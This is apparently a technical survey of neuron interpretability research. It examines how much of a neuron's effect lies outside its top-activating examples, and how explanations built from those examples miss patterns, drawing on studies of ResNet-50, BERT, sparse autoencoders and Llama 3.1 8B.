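Real gradients vary from input to input. If their size is unrelated to the activation, the shares stay the same on average. If the gradient grows in proportion to the activation, the effect is proportional to the activation squared, and the top 1% of activations accounts for 16% of the effect in a neuron whose activations are exponentially distributed. If later layers saturate so that the effect grows only with the square root of the activation, the top 1% accounts for 2.7%. Estimating the shares for real neurons therefore requires measuring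 both the activation distribution and the gradient.

A neuron's activation distribution is easy to measure, but pooling neurons can give the wrong shape. *Activation Magnitudes Matter on Their Own*, a post on what transformer activations reveal about the input text, describes activations as following logistic-like or heavier-tailed distributions. In a logistic distribution, the largest 1% of activations by absolute value would account for 4.5% of the total absolute activation. However, the post treats every entry of an activation vector as a draw from one distribution, and mixing entries with different scales makes the tail heavier. For example, if two neurons have normally distributed activations but one has ten times the spread, the top 1% accounts for 3.6% of the total for each neuron separately and 6.1% for the pooled values.

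### Ablating every channel of ResNet-50

Oikarinen and Weng directly measured how much of a neuron's effect lies below its top activations in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each channel (or filter) to zero in turn and compared the network's outputs with the originals on the 50,000 labelled images in the ImageNet validation set.

For channel $k$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, they define the impact as

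$$I_k(x, y) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y) - \Delta L_k(x,y)}{2}$$

$\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k$ is a score divided by the number of images that the full network classifies correctly. The score is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the channel, −1 if it does so only without the channel, and 0 otherwise. The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, and $\Delta L_k$ is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the full network's total loss. The impact is positive if the channel helped.

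They then rank the images by the channel's activation, averaged over all positions in the image. Top Impact is the share of total absolute impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ of this ranking:

$$\frac{\text{sum of } |I_k| \text{ over the top fraction } \beta \text{ of images}}{\text{sum of } |I_k| \text{ over all images}}$$

If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal $\beta$. The table gives Oikarinen and Weng's averages, from the first convolution to the last group of layers. The final column gives the values from the exponential formula above.

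| Images included | Conv 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 0.45% | 0.57% | 1.37% | 2.01% | 1.52% | 1.44% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 33.0% |
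| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

The first two rows match the images existing methods use. MILAN, which trains a network to describe image neurons, uses the 15 most activating images, and CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to concepts, uses 100. Those 100 images account for about 1.5% of a channel's impact. Interpolating between the rows gives roughly 6% for the top percentile.

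Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a neuron's impact is "distributed quite evenly across all inputs". This is a fair description of the first convolution, where the top half of the images accounts for 55% of the impact, but less so of layer 4, where the top tenth accounts for 39% and the bottom half for only 15%. In later layers, the impact is concentrated on higher activations, but not on the few highest. Averaged over all channels, 46% of the impact lies between the median and the 90th percentile.

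The "All" column stays close to the exponential one down to the top 10%, but this may be a coincidence, because the column averages early layers that are much flatter than an exponential with a last layer that is somewhat steeper. We also can't tell from the match whether the activations are exponential and the gradients constant. But the 1.5% isn't surprising, since an ordinary distribution like the exponential, with effect proportional to activation, would give almost the same figure.

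### What an absolute change measures

Top Impact adds up absolute values, so images on which the channel helps and images on which it hurts both increase the total. The total measures how much the channel changes the predictions, whether or not it improves them. The top activations could account for a very different share of the improvement.

Suppose a channel detects snowmobiles, and removing it raises the loss by 2.0 on each of 100 snowmobile images. On 9,900 other images it has a small activation with no useful function, and removing it changes the loss by 0.1, up or down at random. The absolute changes add up to 200 on the snowmobiles and 990 on the rest, so the top 1% of images accounts for 17% of the total. If we keep the signs, the changes on the other images largely cancel, leaving a net change of around 10 in either direction, and nearly all of the channel's net benefit comes from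 the snowmobiles.

These small changes are real side effects of a channel that is rarely at zero, not measurement noise, because a fixed network always gives the same output for the same image. But if the aim is to find out what the channel is for, summing their absolute values over thousands of images overstates the importance of the lower range. This overstatement is limited, because setting a channel to zero changes nothing when it is already zero and little when it is close to zero.

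Reporting the signed total for each range would help separate these cases, though cancellation wouldn't prove that the lower activations are meaningless. For example, a channel that raises the probability of "husky" on pictures of both huskies and wolves improves the model's predictions for huskies but worsens them for wolves. These effects cancel, even though the channel responds to something definite in both kinds of picture. Another check is to shift the layer's output by the same amount in a random direction. If that changed the loss just as much, the size of the channel's effect wouldn't be evidence that it had a specific function on those images.

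Averaging over positions also moves some strong responses into the lower range. A channel that fires strongly at only one position has a low average for that image, but ablation still removes the strong response. This probably matters most in early layers, which have more positions. In the standard network, the first convolution has 12,544 positions per image and the last group of layers has 49. Part of the evenness in the early columns may therefore come from the averaging.

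Saturation can lower the measured effect of a channel on its top images. On a clear picture of a snowmobile, the network may be nearly certain, and other channels may support the same answer. Removing one channel then hardly changes the loss, even at its highest activation. The accuracy term probably introduces less bias. A tiny change can flip the answer when two classes are almost tied, but smaller changes flip proportionally fewer images, so over 50,000 images these flips mostly add scatter.

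These problems don't make it likely that the top 100 images carry most of a channel's impact. Even if four fifths of the absolute impact outside those images were an artefact, the top 100's average share would rise only from 1.5% to about 7%. The exact figures for the lower ranges are less certain, and they come from one image classifier. They also don't show what the channel responds to at lower activations.

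### Neurons with low average activation

In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) looked for neurons that reveal the different ways a network arrives at the same answer. For each layer, their method tries to find the smallest set of neurons that contains all the layer's information about the output, using a statistical test that limits the expected share of wrongly included neurons. It then clusters the images of a class by the activations of the selected neurons.

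They applied this to Inception-v3, another image classifier, with four clusters per class. Among images classified as goldfish, one cluster shows single fish and another shows shoals, and neuron 322 at the end of a middle block (Mixed6e) is active in only one of the two. Among images classified as bees, neuron 305 in the same layer separates pictures of a single bee from pictures dominated by flowers. Neither neuron is among the most active for its class, so a search limited to each class's most active neurons would miss both.

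This is limited evidence about lower activations, because Vu and colleagues compare each neuron's average activation with that of other neurons on the same class. Neuron 322 may have a low average because it is silent on many goldfish pictures, even if it fires strongly relative to its own range on the others. It distinguishes two kinds of goldfish picture, but the histograms don't measure how much it affects the score for "goldfish". Vu and colleagues did test the effect of neurons that their method selects, by adding noise to them in a small digit classifier, but those tests don't include neurons 322 and 305.

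The example does show that a baseline of zero leaves out the information in a neuron's silence. If neuron 322 is silent on one kind of picture, ablating it to zero there has no effect, so its Top Impact would be zero for those images, even though its silence carries as much information about the kind of picture as its firing does. Measured relative to its mean over all goldfish images, a silent neuron has a nonzero contribution wherever later layers are sensitive to it. The mean baseline lowered the share for the mostly silent neuron in the first table for the same reason.

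### Sparse features

The best-known argument for focusing on high activations comes from research on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active on any token. In the Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of the features responds to Arabic script. Only 25% of tokens are Arabic when this feature is barely active, but 98% are when its activation is above 5.

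The researchers argue that strong activations are the most important to interpret correctly because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. In a one-layer model this follows almost directly, since each feature affects the logits almost linearly. For deeper models, they say the argument rests on conjectures and heuristics. When they removed the feature, the predictions also changed more where it had been more active.

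That comparison concerns the effect on each token. To account for frequency, they use an activation-weighted histogram, which they credit to *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of neurons in an image model. That study raised the possibility that a neuron behaves quite differently at non-extreme activations. An ordinary histogram counts the tokens at each activation level, while a weighted one multiplies each count by the level. Suppose there are ten tokens with an activation of 0.5 for every one with an activation of 8. The ordinary histogram is ten times higher at 0.5, but the weighted one is higher at 8, by 8 to 5. For the Arabic feature, most of the weighted total comes from text in Arabic script, so the unrelated tokens with weak activations matter less than their number suggests.

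With a zero baseline and a linear effect, the weighted histogram shows the same quantity as $S(p)$. The results for ResNet-50 and for the Arabic feature differ partly because the feature is so rarely active. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so the feature can be active on at most 0.16% of all tokens. Even its weakest activations are therefore in its top percentile. The feature's usual activation is zero, and "weak" in this research means low within the active range.

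Even for this Arabic feature, the top examples account for little of the total effect. Bricken and colleagues computed correlations for the feature over about 40 million tokens, of which up to 65,000 could have activated it. If its nonzero activations were exponentially distributed, the top 20 would account for about 0.3% of the total activation. A description based on those 20 can still work well because most of the remaining activation is also on Arabic text.

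In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On an average token, fewer than 300 of at least a million features are active, so the average feature is active on less than 0.03% of tokens. They too found that features become less specific as they weaken. They write that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, which supports a claim about a feature's effect on individual tokens but not about its total effect across all tokens.

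They also report that rounding weak activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. That error is a sum of squares, so weak activations count for less than they would in a linear total. If a feature's nonzero activations are exponentially distributed, discarding the lower half removes 15% of the total activation but only 3% of the sum of squares. If the effect on the output is linear, a small rise in reconstruction error could therefore mean a loss of effect several times as large.

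DebugML, a machine-learning blog, adds evidence from directions inside transformers that represent a labelled concept. Activations on tokens with the concept mostly overlap with activations on tokens without it, and the two separate only among a small fraction of the highest values. This suggests that the highest activations are the better place to detect a concept, but it doesn't measure how much the overlapping values affect the output. A neuron also may not behave like a direction chosen to match a concept.

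### Language-model neurons

No one seems to have published a measurement of Top Impact, or any equivalent breakdown by activation quantile, for a language model's neurons. Recent studies that ablate language-model neurons vary other things. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the top 0.05%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% of positively attributed neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The strongest domain-specific effects came mostly from neurons at the top of the ranking. That ranking compares neurons with one another, so the result shows that a few neurons matter most for a task, whatever their activations were.

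*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* tested every subset of some small groups of neurons. For a group of nine that handles the plural "-s", this meant running 512 combinations on 100 prompts each. The experiment shows which neurons in the group the behaviour depends on, but not whether they matter mainly when they fire strongly. Testing that would take a different experiment, such as ablating each neuron only on prompts where its activation falls within a chosen range.

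The closest evidence comes from *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), which studied neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers selected a small set that they class as highly "entangled" and clamped only their negative pre-activations, the values that enter the nonlinearity. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose far more than when random neurons were clamped the same way. The researchers had to perturb at least ten times as many of the least entangled neurons to do equal damage. The nonlinearity, SiLU, gives outputs close to zero for negative inputs, so the clamping removed only small gate outputs.

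This shows that small gate outputs can matter a great deal in a language model, at least for selected neurons, but it doesn't measure how much of a neuron's effect lies below its top percentile of activations. A negative gate value doesn't always mean a small activation, and negative values may be common for one neuron and rare for another. Also, the perplexity increases from clamping each side of a neuron's range separately may not add up to the increase from clamping both.

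Arora and colleagues have already run a calculation that would supply much of the data for a direct answer. In *ADAG*, they computed the contribution of every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to the logit of the correct next token, at every position in 100 web documents cut to 128 tokens. They sorted the contributions by distance to see how far the most influential neuron was from the token it helped to predict. In layer 0, it was at an earlier position more than half the time. Sorting the same contributions by each neuron's own activation quantile instead would give an estimate of $S(p)$ without assuming a constant gradient. With about 12,800 tokens, each neuron's top percentile would contain about 128, enough for a rough estimate of that share but far too few to study the extreme values from which explanations are built.

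## How are explanations built from top examples, and what do they leave out?

Top examples account for only a small share of a neuron's total effect, but an explanation built from them may still describe the rest correctly. It can miss a pattern if researchers select excerpts that don't show it, or if the model given those excerpts doesn't detect it.

### From a corpus to a description

The method for language models comes from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. According to Oikarinen and Weng, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that GPT-4 was given each excerpt's tokens with the neuron's activation on them, and had to write a short description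 of what the neuron fires on.

Most of these explanations were poor. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting the neuron's activations, and that the explanations were often too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

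In October 2024, Choi and colleagues applied an improved version of the method to every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their corpus combined the first 65 tokens of each of a million chat conversations with random 65-token excerpts from a ten-billion-token sample of web text. They put the 30 tokens that open Llama's chat format before every excerpt, so the model processed web text as if a user had sent it.

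They ran the model over this corpus and, for each neuron, kept one list of the excerpts with its most positive activations and another of those with its most negative. In each excerpt they marked the tokens on which the neuron was most active. Bills and colleagues had written a number from 0 to 10 next to every token. Choi and colleagues got better descriptions by putting double curly braces around the tokens above a cut-off, which shows where the neuron fires but not how strongly. They adjusted the cut-off so that at least three tokens were marked.

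A language model called the explainer then read 10 to 20 exemplars and proposed a description. For the published database, the explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task. It made 25 proposals for each polarity of each neuron, using varying sets of exemplars, for a total of about 23 million proposals. The researchers kept the proposal that best predicted the neuron's activations on other excerpts, most of which also came from the top of its range. The total cost was about \$21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

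Drawing many proposals helps because the explainer often misses the pattern. The exemplars for neuron 8883 in layer 31 (L31/N8883) include a legal notice in capitals, a chat reply in Russian, a bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. All four contain the letters "ab", in Cyrillic in the Russian reply. Only one of the five published proposals clearly identified them. It listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and had the highest score, 0.86. Another proposal, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08.

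### Twenty excerpts out of 667,000

Choi and colleagues don't give the total number of excerpts, but they write that each third of the corpus contains equal numbers of chat and web excerpts. If that means one web excerpt for every conversation, the third they took their exemplars from contains about 667,000 excerpts, and 20 exemplars are 0.003% of it. If they had instead cut all ten billion tokens of web text into excerpts, the share would be nearly 80 times smaller.

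The 15 images that MILAN uses for an image neuron amount to 0.03% of the ImageNet validation set, ten times the share in the Llama pipeline. In each image, the method, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, highlights the regions where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile. A captioning model, trained on 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for such sets of images, then looks for the description $d$ of the exemplars $E$ with the highest value of

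$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The first term favours descriptions that a person would probably give these images. The second penalises descriptions that a person might give any neuron, because people often write something accurate but generic. For example, annotators described one neuron as responding to text when it responds specifically to text on screens.

If a Llama neuron's effect followed the exponential distribution from the previous section, the top 0.003% of inputs would account for about 0.03% of the effect, compared with 0.26% for 15 images in ResNet-50.

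A small random sample can be representative, which is why pollsters can estimate how a country will vote from a thousand people. Exemplars, however, are the least typical inputs in the corpus. Random excerpts wouldn't be much better for a neuron that is usually inactive, since twenty of them would probably show nothing of interest.

### How a pattern gets lost

Suppose a neuron responds to both scripture and decimal numbers. Scripture appears in one excerpt out of 10,000, and the neuron's peak activation on it averages 8. Decimals appear in one excerpt out of 100, with an average peak of 1. Both sets of peaks are exponentially distributed. In a corpus of 667,000 excerpts, decimals then account for 93% of the neuron's total peak activation, but the 20 excerpts with the highest peaks include, on average, fewer than one with a decimal. Any explainer that sees only those 20 excerpts would describe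 this as a scripture neuron.

This is selection loss, in which the relevant inputs never reach the explainer. Selection loss depends on how much the two responses differ in strength. If the average peak on scripture were 4 instead of 8, about eight of the top 20 excerpts would contain decimals. The explainer could then describe both patterns, but it might still write "Bible verses" and leave out the decimals. That would be description loss, in which a pattern appears in the excerpts but not in the explanation.

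A better explainer or more proposals can reduce description loss, although Choi and colleagues found that the average score levels off as the number of proposals grows. Reducing selection loss requires choosing different excerpts. A wrong description looks the same in either case, so one has to read the exemplars to tell which loss occurred.

### Plural subjects described as "podem"

Arora and colleagues provide a clear case of description loss. They examined a subject–verb agreement circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". The neuron with the highest attribution at the subject noun was L19/N12056, which also appears in the circuit at the preposition and the second noun.

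Its automatic descriptions don't suggest any link to grammatical number. The one for its positive side is about the token "podem", and the one for its negative side is about "direct references to objects or concepts". When Arora and colleagues read the exemplars themselves, they found that the negative side fires on plural subjects in English, such as "they" and "The most common types". The positive side fires less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. "Podem", which means "they can", is one of these forms, so the explainer found a correct token but missed that it is plural, which is the property that matters for agreement.

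L17/N4140, which has the second-highest attribution at the subject noun, is similar. Arora and colleagues found that its positive side fires on plural nouns in several languages, but the automatic description is about "words indicating qualities or categories".

Neither neuron is evidence of selection loss, because the exemplars already included the plurals. Unlike the explainer, Arora and colleagues knew that the task was about grammatical number, so they knew what to look for. They allow that definiteness or other signs of a grammatical subject may also trigger L19/N12056. Some descriptions of other neurons in the same circuit are more useful, such as one about third-person plural pronouns.

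People don't generally write better descriptions from exemplars than the explainer does. Choi and colleagues had a human expert describe 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same kind of exemplars. The automatic descriptions scored higher for 75 of the neurons, although the scoring model had been trained on descriptions like these. They still scored higher for 65 with a scoring model that hadn't been trained on such descriptions.

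MILAN's descriptions also leave out some of what neurons respond to. One image neuron responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but its description omits the cupcakes. Other descriptions mistake brass instruments for noodle dishes, or describe the background instead of the highlighted region.

Sometimes the description alone doesn't show which loss occurred. Arora and colleagues also traced the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct uses to add two numbers below 100. The negative side of L28/N10436 contributes mainly when the sum ends in 7. When a sum that ends in 7 is compared with one that doesn't, the neuron's attribution is higher for the sum ending in 7 99% of the time. The automatic description is about years and US presidents, but both its example years, 2017 and 1797, end in 7. The exemplars probably showed the pattern, and the explainer mistook it for a historical theme.

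The negative side of L21/N10677 tracks sums that end in 1 just as closely, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. The explainer may have overlooked a pattern of final digits in the exemplars. Or the exemplars may contain nothing like arithmetic, because the neuron's activations on sums are too low to be included among them. Finding out which is true would require reading the exemplars and looking up the quantiles of the neuron's activations on the additions.

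### One unit, several meanings

The best-known demonstration of selection loss comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the sentences that most activated a unit in each of four datasets. For unit 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora are about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they are about events and begin with a date. In novels, they describe somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have a clear and consistent explanation and no reason to doubt it.

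To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets and in only 14% of the random ones. On average, a unit's top sets suggested 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Pooling the datasets wouldn't necessarily have revealed all of a unit's patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of a unit's top ten activations in pairs of datasets and found that they overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the unit more strongly than any sentence from the other. A top-ten list drawn from both would therefore have contained only the first dataset's sentences and omitted the pattern in the second.

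It is uncertain how far this applies to the neurons of a model like Llama, because the BERT units are coordinates of the final layer's output at a special marker before each sentence, not neurons in an MLP. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion along random directions, where 82% of the top sets had a pattern. They attribute it partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. An MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which Arora and colleagues suggest encourages features to line up with single neurons. This might make the illusion weaker in MLP neurons.

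The experiment also doesn't test ordinary activations. Each list holds the top ten of at least 58,000 sentences, so every sentence on it is high in the unit's range for that dataset. The experiment does show that explanations can fail well above the middle of a unit's range, and that the choice of corpus can determine which explanation a unit gets.

The choice of text varies between projects. Feldhus and Kopf list three projects that describe neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, each using different text. Choi and colleagues use chats and web pages, and the other two use the public text collections The Pile and C4. The same neuron could therefore get three different descriptions, each accurate for its own corpus. A corpus may also lack some text altogether. Choi and colleagues cut every conversation after 65 tokens, so their exemplars can't include anything a neuron responds to late in a long conversation.

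### The neurons behind "Austin"

For the question about the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. Arora and colleagues picked only 23 of them (9%) for their meaningful descriptions, and sorted those 23 into groups with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

Even some of the 23 fit only loosely. The description of L0/N12136, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, is mainly about Houston. Dallas may activate this neuron less than Houston does, and "cities in Texas" might describe both responses. If so, the description is too narrow but still useful, since a reader can guess the connection. A reader who took the description literally would have discarded the neuron.

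The low share suggests that descriptions built from top exemplars often don't reveal what a neuron contributes to a particular answer. Arora and colleagues say that circuit tracing needs better automatic descriptions, among other things. But the other 234 descriptions weren't all failures. The researchers were looking for the clearest examples, and some of the remaining neurons may have had reasonable descriptions that added nothing to the researchers' account.

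The selection also doesn't show how strongly the 234 neurons fired relative to their own usual range, because Arora and colleagues don't report activation quantiles. A neuron with an unhelpful description could have fired in its top percentile, on text much like its exemplars, and simply been poorly described. It could also have fired at an ordinary level, in response to something its exemplars don't contain.

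### The case for top exemplars

Top exemplars are easy to collect. A program can find them for every neuron in one pass over a corpus, because it only has to keep a short list for each polarity of each neuron and replace an entry whenever it finds a more extreme one. The explainer then reads a few pages of text per neuron.

Top examples are also the easiest inputs to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng, who argue against relying on them, cite work by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showing that people can often interpret an image neuron's highest activations but have much more trouble with a larger part of its activation range. If nobody can find a pattern in the lower activations, adding them to the explainer's prompt might only make the description vaguer.

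MILAN's descriptions, each based on fifteen images, have also helped identify neurons worth removing, though Hernandez and colleagues call them "partial and potentially noisy". They trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the name of the correct class written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with randomly chosen names. The misleading names reduced its accuracy from 69.9% to 58.8%. They then found neurons whose descriptions mentioned text, words or letters, and removed 13 of them, starting with those that mattered least for ordinary accuracy. This recovered 4.9 percentage points, while choosing from all neurons in the same way recovered less than one. They had used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop removing neurons, and without them the gain was 3.1 points.

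The method works best when a neuron responds to one thing at varying strengths, as neuron A would if it fired weakly on text that resembles a date. A description of the top examples then fits the neuron's whole range of activations fairly well, even if those examples account for little of its total effect.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for such gradual patterns in BERT by checking whether particular words become steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rises. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as unit 275's activation rises. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of unit-word pairs showed a steady trend. Only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia sentences, so even a trend that holds across a unit's whole range in one kind of text often doesn't carry over to another.

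## What do a neuron's lower and negative activations respond to?

An explanation built from top exemplars may not hold at an ordinary activation, depending on what the neuron is responding to at that level. There are five main possibilities.

| What the ordinary activation reflects | What one would observe | Does the top-exemplar explanation hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The same concept, more weakly | Text at this level resembles the exemplars, but less closely or less often | Mostly |
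| A different concept | Text at this level has a theme that the exemplars lack | No |
| A small part in a pattern spread over many neurons | No theme in this neuron alone, but many neurons shift slightly together when the pattern is present | No, because it leaves out the pattern |
| A standing offset | Nearly the same activation on every input | It may fit the exemplars, but it doesn't explain the offset |
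| Noise that happens to meet a large gradient | No theme, and a contribution that vanishes or changes sign when one rewords the input | No, and no other explanation would |

A neuron can also combine several of these, such as a large offset with small variations that depend on a concept.

In language models, researchers have documented the first of the five for sparse features and the fourth for neurons. We have direct evidence only from image models that one neuron responds to different concepts at different activation strengths, although a language-model neuron can respond to different things when its activation is positive than when it is negative. Nobody seems to have demonstrated the third or the fifth for neurons at ordinary activations, though both are plausible.

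### The same concept, more weakly

Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script. Three quarters of its weakest activations fall on other text, but Arabic is still about 190 times as common among them as in the training text overall. A weak activation therefore makes it much more likely that the token is Arabic, though it probably still isn't.

A neuron can't behave like this over most of its range unless its concept is common. Suppose a concept appears on 1% of tokens. 40% of tokens lie between the neuron's median and its 90th percentile. Even if every token with the concept fell in that range, they would make up only 2.5% of the tokens there. The Arabic feature avoids this limit because it is silent on more than 99.8% of tokens.

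A label like "Bible verses" therefore can't describe what a neuron responds to on most ordinary tokens, because few of them come from scripture. The neuron could be responding to a common or graded property, such as how formal the text is or how likely a number is to come next. The narrow label can still be roughly right about a particular token, as with the "Houston" neuron on "Dallas", even if most of that neuron's activations at the same level are unrelated to Texas.

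Top exemplars should explain sparse features better than they explain neurons, because a sparse feature is closer to having a single meaning and is inactive on nearly all the tokens where a neuron would have an ordinary activation.

The advantage depends on the features being sparse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with different limits on how many features could be active at once. With a limit of 512, close to the 768 numbers in the model's residual stream, many features became active on a large share of tokens. The paper also reports, anecdotally, that the features were noticeably less interpretable.

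### Different concepts at different strengths

La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, a doctoral thesis, explains separate parts of a neuron's activation range in image classifiers. His method, clustered compositional explanations, divides a neuron's activations into several ranges. For each range, it searches for a logical combination of labelled concepts that appears in the same places in the images. If $M$ is the set of positions where the activation is in the range and $C$ is the set where the concept appears, the score is their intersection over union:

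$$\mathrm{IoU}(M, C) = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

A neuron's best label can change completely from one activation range to another. La Rosa's example is neuron 368, whose ranges have the unrelated labels "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park". An explanation based only on this neuron's top images would leave out two of the three. He also gives an example of a specialized neuron, whose labels don't diverge like this.

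A change of label is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the search returns a best-scoring label even for a range where the neuron responds to nothing in particular. The score also favours labels that cover about as much of the images as the range does. Suppose a low range covers 40% of all positions. A concept that covers 1% can't score above 0.025, even if it lies entirely within the range. A concept that covers 40% but is unrelated to the neuron would overlap with the range on about 16% of positions and score 0.25. The label could therefore change from a small object to "sky" only because the lower range is larger.

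La Rosa acknowledges that not every range has a meaningful label, and classes some as unspecialized or only weakly specialized. For the others, one could check whether the label predicts the neuron's activation on new images better than a random label of the same size. If three unrelated labels for the same neuron passed this check, that would be strong evidence that the neuron responds to different concepts at different activation strengths.

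No comparable study of activation ranges seems to exist for language-model neurons. The BERT units in the previous section had different themes in different datasets, but those themes came from each unit's highest activations.

### Opposite signs

Comparing a language-model neuron's positive and negative activations gives better evidence that it responds to different concepts. In the subject–verb agreement circuit, Arora and colleagues found that the positive examples for neuron L30/N11158 are about the English pronoun "it", while its negative examples are Russian nouns and pronouns. Neuron L30/N13476 activates positively at the end of English phrases that join two names, such as "Chen and Sandino", and negatively on plural forms in other languages, such as the German verb "werden".

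A neuron's positive and negative activations sometimes respond to related things. L29/N10537 fires before forms of the verb "to be", positively before the Dutch "zijn" and negatively before the English "'m". In the addition task, the negative side of L28/N9154 contributes mainly when the sum ends in 8, and its positive side contributes more when the sum ends in 7. L28/N10436 has a similar pattern with 7 and 6. Such neurons may follow a numerical quantity that changes sign between neighbouring digits.

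The findings about words concern extreme activations, and those about digits don't include quantiles, so neither set shows what happens when an activation is only slightly negative.

Activations can be slightly negative because SiLU and GELU, a similar function, turn negative inputs into small negative outputs, whereas the older ReLU turns them into zero. GELU is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

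| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.015 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

As the input falls below zero, both functions dip slightly below zero and then return towards it. In a model that uses GELU without a gate, the most negative activation is about −0.17, at an input of about −0.75. Strongly negative inputs give almost the same activation as an input of zero.

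In a gated neuron, a large $x_{\text{in}}$ can magnify these values, but activations from a positive gate grow far larger. When $x_{\text{in}}$ is 5, a gate input of −1 gives an activation of −1.3 and a gate input of 3 gives 14.3. As with the "again" neuron, top exemplars will therefore rarely include activations from a negative gate.

### Small gate values and grammar

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* provides the best evidence that these small values matter in language models. The researchers zeroed the negative gate inputs of "entangled" neurons, which in this experiment were the 1% in each layer with the least bell-shaped distribution of gate inputs. They then gave the model pairs of nearly identical sentences and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. Guessing would score 50% on this test.

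One control ablated a random 1% of neurons in the same way. Another ablated the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, enough of them to raise perplexity as much as the main ablation did. This took 40% of each layer in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

| Model | Unchanged | Selected 1% | Random 1% | Control matched on perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
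| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

Accuracy fell almost to chance for Llama and Mistral, but only by about six points for Qwen. The drop also depended on the test. On BLiMP, a broader set of grammatical contrasts, Llama's accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 77.5%.

Ablating the selected neurons is unlikely to cause only general damage, given the results of the matched control. Across eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, Llama lost about 11 points on average under the control and only 4 under the main ablation. On the grammar tests, the main ablation did more damage than the control. It also made determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs harder for Llama to predict than the control did, but it had no such effect on nouns or ordinary verbs.

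The researchers also reversed the sign of the negative gate outputs instead of setting them to zero. Reversing the sign in 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, whereas zeroing the negative values in 2% only about doubled it in Llama and Mistral. The researchers conclude that the sign itself carries essential information.

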